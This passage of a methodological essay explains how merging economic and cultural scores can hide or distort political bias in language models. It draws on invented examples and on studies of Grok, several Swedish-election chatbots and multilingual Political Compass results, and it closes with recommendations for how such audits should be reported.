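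Changes over time can cancel in the same way. Suppose an update moves a model's economic score from −0.2 to +0.1 and its cultural score from −0.2 to −0.5. The average stays at −0.2, so an auditor who tracks only the average would report no change.

Something partly like this happened to Grok in 2025. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, had complained that some of its answers were too progressive, and xAI repeatedly rewrote Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's question. The New York Times recreated earlier versions of Grok using system prompts from different dates, then asked each version 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, the answers became more conservative on economic and civic issues and more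 left-wing on social ones. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* differs slightly, reporting that by 11 July more than half the answers had moved right, especially on government and the economy, while answers on topics such as abortion and discrimination "still leaned left".

The two accounts agree about economics but leave it unclear whether the social answers moved left or were already there. In either case, most answers moved right, so a single score would have shown a move to the right, and a reader could reasonably have assumed that it applied to abortion as well. A separate social score would still have hidden at least one answer that moved sharply against the general pattern on social questions. On 8 July Grok wrote that there are "potentially infinite" genders, and three days later it wrote that there are only two.

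### The mix of questions

An aggregate score also depends on how many questions of each kind the auditor asks. If *w* is the share of cultural statements in the questionnaire, then

aggregate = (1 − *w*) × economic score + *w* × cultural score

For the invented model, this simplifies to 0.5 − *w*. Its aggregate can therefore fall on either side of zero without any change in its opinions:

| Questionnaire | Cultural share | Aggregate |
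|---|---|---|
| Three economic statements for each cultural one | 25% | +0.25 |
| Equal numbers | 50% | 0 |
| Same mix as the Political Compass Test (18 economic, 43 social) | 70% | −0.20 |
| Three cultural statements for each economic one | 75% | −0.25 |

Balancing the questionnaire is hard because many issues don't clearly belong to either scale. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, the study of six models before Sweden's 2026 election, took 97 of its 107 issues from popular voting-advice quizzes. Of these, 32 concern the economy, taxes, labour, welfare and health, and another 32 concern crime, migration, rights and culture. The other 33 are about climate and energy, education, and foreign policy and defence. The invented model's aggregate would be +0.17 if it answered those 33 as it answers economic questions, and −0.17 if it answered them as it answers cultural questions.

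A large questionnaire can also dilute a difference that is confined to one area. The Swedish study gave each model 77 kinds of writing task on each issue, with neutral, positive and negative wording, and collected about 148,000 texts in total. The researchers scored each text from −2 (only arguments against the proposal) to +2 (only arguments for it). With neutral wording, Grok 4.3 differed most from the other five models on migration, crime and gender:

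| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

On most of the migration and crime issues that the study singles out, the gap was between 0.7 and 0.9 points. If Grok were 0.8 points more conservative on all 32 issues about crime, migration, rights and culture, and no different on the other 65, the average over all 97 would show a gap of only 0.26 points. The real average gap would probably be smaller, because the 0.8 figure is based on issues the study singled out for their large differences.

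An auditor who averages answers without first deciding which side each proposal is on can miss a difference between models. On the two gender proposals, the plain averages are almost the same, at +0.73 for Grok and +0.81 for the other models. If the auditor reverses the score for the third legal gender, so that positive numbers are conservative on both proposals, the averages become +1.19 for Grok and −0.02 for the other models.

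The study gives no overall economic score, although it could have calculated one from its 32 economic and welfare issues. Its results therefore show that Grok's responses are tougher on migration and crime than the other models', but not whether they also favor lower taxes. One issue on which Grok stood out, whether immigrants should have to meet certain requirements to receive welfare, is partly economic and partly cultural.

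The study merges its issues when it compares models with parties, averaging the absolute difference between each model's and each party's positions over the 97 issues. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, with distances between 1.45 and 1.52. Grok was just as close to the conservative Moderates, at 1.49 for both parties, and further from the Left Party than any other model. After correction for the number of comparisons, no model's distances to the parties differed by a statistically significant amount. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) sums up the result by placing most of the models near the middle of Swedish politics.

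That summary is fair but incomplete, because the distances contain little information about direction. The parties' positions are coded −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. On each issue, a model that was always neutral would be 1 point from a party that mildly agreed or disagreed and 2 points from one that did so strongly. It would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party stood for. A model could also be close to the Social Democrats for different reasons, because the study describes them as slightly left on economics but as having moved right on crime and defence.

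### The same average from different opinions

Scores don't have to cancel exactly for an average to mislead. Here are three invented models that have each answered 20 economic and 20 cultural statements without any neutral answers:

| Economic score | Cultural score | Left-wing economic answers | Left-wing cultural answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| −0.6 | 0 | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
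| +0.2 | −0.8 | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

All three models give 26 left-wing answers out of 40 and average −0.3, so a newspaper could call each of them "moderately left-leaning". But the model in the last row is slightly right-wing on economics, so someone who used it to think through a tax proposal would tend to get the opposite advice from someone who used the model in the middle row.

Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025), in *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, found two real models with almost the same average and quite different leans. They asked seven open models to write articles on 1,000 political topics from a Democratic and a Republican perspective, and articles on 1,048 economic headlines from a socialist and a capitalist one. Each model then read its own two articles on a topic, in random order and without being told how they had been produced, and chose the one it preferred. The last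 column is the plain average of the two percentages:

| Model | Chose the Democratic article | Chose the socialist article | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 74% | 59% | 66.5% |
| Qwen | 59% | 67% | 63% |
| Phi-4 | 76% | 49% | 62.5% |
| Gemma | 67% | 54% | 60.5% |
| Mistral | 59% | 49% | 54% |
| Llama | 54% | 47% | 50.5% |
| Command R7B | 52% | 45% | 48.5% |

Qwen and Phi-4 differ by half a point on the average score, well within sampling error, but by 17 and 18 points, in opposite directions, on the two separate measures. Phi-4 has the strongest Democratic preference of the seven models and no detectable economic preference, while Qwen has the strongest socialist preference and only a moderate Democratic one. The average would rank Phi-4 further left if there were slightly more political topics, and Qwen further left if there were slightly more economic headlines.

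Qwen and GLM, the two models with the clearest socialist preference, are both Chinese, and Kennedy and colleagues suggest this may reflect regional ideologies. Two models are weak evidence for that explanation, and Qwen's preference was also less firm than it looks. When a neutral article was available as a third choice, Qwen picked it 38 percent of the time, the socialist article 35 percent and the capitalist one 27 percent. GLM still picked the socialist article most often, 45 percent of the time.

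The two measures don't exactly match the economic and cultural scales. The political topics include healthcare and financial issues, so a preference for Democratic articles is partly economic. This overlap should make the measures correlate more strongly than purely economic and cultural scales would, but the correlation across the seven models is only about 0.27. A model might also choose its socialist article because it wrote that one better. The models are small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and date from around 2024. Their larger successors may behave differently.

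### Distance from the centre

Another way to merge two scores is to measure how far the model is from the centre of the map, in any direction. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, translated the Political Compass Test into Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi and gave it to 13 models. They define a model's bias score as

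bias = √(economic² + social²)

and call a model neutral if its score is below 1. Unlike an average, this score can't be zero for a model that is right-wing on economics and equally far left on culture. It would also separate the three invented models that all averaged −0.3, since their distances from the centre are about 0.42, 0.60 and 0.82. But squaring removes the signs, so the bias score doesn't show even whether a model is on the left or the right.

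In Urdu, GPT-4-turbo scored −2.38 on the economic axis and −1.54 on the social one, which makes it left-wing and libertarian. Mistral-7B scored +2.50 and +1.23, which makes it right-wing and authoritarian. Their bias scores are nearly identical, at 2.83 and 2.79, although the models are on opposite sides of the map and 5.6 points apart. Nadeem and colleagues publish both coordinates, so readers can see this difference. But they also list a second set of coordinates for GPT-4-turbo in Urdu, −0.25 and −1.18, which would give it a bias score of only 1.2, so individual values need some caution.

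Noise creates a further problem because a distance can't be negative. Random errors to the left and right tend to cancel when scores are averaged over many runs, but every error increases a centrist model's distance from the centre. The variances that Debevc and colleagues found for random answers, 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social one, imply a typical distance of √(3.91 + 1.54), or about 2.3. If those scores follow bell curves around the centre, a model that answered at random would exceed the cut-off of 1 in more than four out of five runs. An auditor would then call the model biased even though it had no political tendency.

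### When merging loses little

An aggregate works well for the many models whose two scores nearly agree. If a model scores −0.40 on economics and −0.35 on culture, its average is −0.375, which is 0.025 from each. Changing the mix of economic and cultural questions makes little difference, because an aggregate always falls between the two scores, in this case between −0.40 and −0.35. If both scores are on the left, the aggregate will be too, whatever the mix.

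The instruction-tuned models that Faulborn and colleagues tested come close to this case, so an auditor could reasonably have reported a single merged score as the main result for them.

To show that two scores agree, an auditor needs enough statements to detect a gap. With 32 statements per scale and the error calculated earlier, each score has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.25. The auditor would usually miss a true gap of 0.3. Finding no significant difference on a short questionnaire is therefore weak grounds for merging the scores. The auditor also has to repeat the comparison after an update, because a new system prompt can move one score and not the other, as seems to have happened with Grok.

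### What two scores can still hide

The economic and cultural scores are also averages, so each can hide opposite shifts on different statements, or under the different conditions in which an auditor presented them.

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French, using the website's official version in each language. They submitted every statement separately and repeated the whole test four times. Each cell gives the economic score followed by the social one, and negative numbers are left-wing or libertarian:

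| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65, −3.87 | −3.53, −3.23 | −0.87, +0.31 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68, −5.28 | −5.75, −6.74 | −6.62, −7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71, −6.09 | −5.81, −6.67 | −7.43, −6.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28, −6.03 | −6.28, −6.44 | −5.96, −6.65 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87, −5.35 | −6.59, −6.55 | −6.18, −7.39 |

Fourteen of the 15 positions are in the left-libertarian quadrant, so a model's two scores from any one language would usually identify the correct quadrant. They would be much less reliable for comparing models. Mistral Large is the least left-wing of the five models on economics in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. Of the ten pairs of models, four or five change order between English and another language, depending on the language and the axis. Some of those pairs were nearly tied, so simply repeating the test could also have changed their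 order.

Averaging over languages would give GPT-3.5 an economic score of −3.35 and a social score of −2.27, hiding that its French answers put it close to the centre and its English ones far to the left. Averaging over models would also obscure the effect of language, because models don't all shift in the same direction. From English to French, GPT-3.5 moved 4.78 points to the right on economics and GPT-5.2 moved 1.72 points to the left.

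Shifts can also cancel within a single score. Qwen's economic score was exactly the same in English and Spanish, even though some answers must have moved left and others right by the same total amount. To see how much each result depended on particular statements, Levy Yeyati and colleagues redrew the statements at random 10,000 times, counting some more than once and leaving others out. The 95 percent interval for Qwen's shift ran from −0.69 to +0.69. If every answer had been the same in both languages, every redraw would have given a shift of zero. Part of the movement in the answers is probably random, since the shift also varied from one run to the next.

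The high correlations in this study can also mislead, because they depend on GPT-3.5, which is far to the right of the other models on both axes. Across all models and runs, the economic and social scores correlated at 0.23 in English, 0.87 in Spanish and 0.93 in French. By the formula used earlier for survey respondents, an average keeps about 96 percent of the variation when the correlation is 0.93, so merging seems nearly harmless in French. Without GPT-3.5, the correlation between the remaining four models' average positions is about 0.05 in French and −0.76 in Spanish. Four models are too few for those figures to mean much, but they show how one unusual model can make the two scales seem to measure the same thing.

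Poor translation doesn't explain most of the language differences. When the researchers replaced the official Spanish and French versions with independent machine translations, 12 of the 13 shifts that had held up when the statements were resampled held up again, in the same direction. Wording did affect some results. GPT-3.5's 2.13-point economic shift to the right between English and Spanish vanished when the researchers paraphrased the statements in both languages. A different political quiz also showed differences between languages, but not always for the same models or in the same direction.

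Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat a score as the result of a particular language, questionnaire and wording, and do not conclude that a model has one ideology in English and another in French. Language does not always matter this much. They cite a 2026 study by Weeber, Ceron and Padó that found very few significant differences across five Western European languages when it used statements from voting-advice quizzes.

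### What a useful report would state

The simplest improvement is to publish the economic and cultural scores separately, even if the headline uses only one number. Readers can then combine the two scores however they like. Publishing the answers to each statement as well would let other researchers check the labels and find shifts that cancel out within a scale.

Each score also needs two uncertainty estimates, one from repeating the test and one from resampling the statements. For GPT-5.2's economic shift between English and French, the standard deviation across runs was 0.44 points, but the interval from resampling the statements was −3.13 to −0.50 points. Both estimates suggest a real shift to the left on this questionnaire, though its size is quite uncertain.

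The report should give the number of statements on each scale, the number where agreement counts as left-wing, and the weights used in any aggregate score. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also recommend reporting results separately for each language and stating which version of the questionnaire the researchers used. For a chatbot, the report should also include the date and the system prompt, because Grok's answers changed within days.

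Finally, the scores need a human comparison group, preferably people who have answered the same statements. The Swedish study contrasts its results with those of a similar American study, in which all the tested models leaned towards the Democrats. The same answers can place a chatbot near the middle of Swedish politics and on the left of American politics. Naming the country isn't quite enough, because the average voter, the average party member and the midpoint between two parties can be at different points on the scale.

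An invented example shows how these details work together. Suppose a model has answered 40 economic and 40 cultural statements, always taking a side, and a representative sample of voters has answered the same ones:

| | Economic | Cultural |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| 95% interval | −0.68 to −0.12 | −0.41 to +0.21 |
| Average voter's score | −0.25 | +0.10 |

The merged score is −0.25, with an interval from about −0.46 to −0.04, which would justify a headline that the model leans left. The separate scores show that only the economic lean is clear. The average voter is also left of the midpoint on economics. Both voter averages fall inside the model's intervals, so this evidence doesn't distinguish the model from the average voter on either scale.
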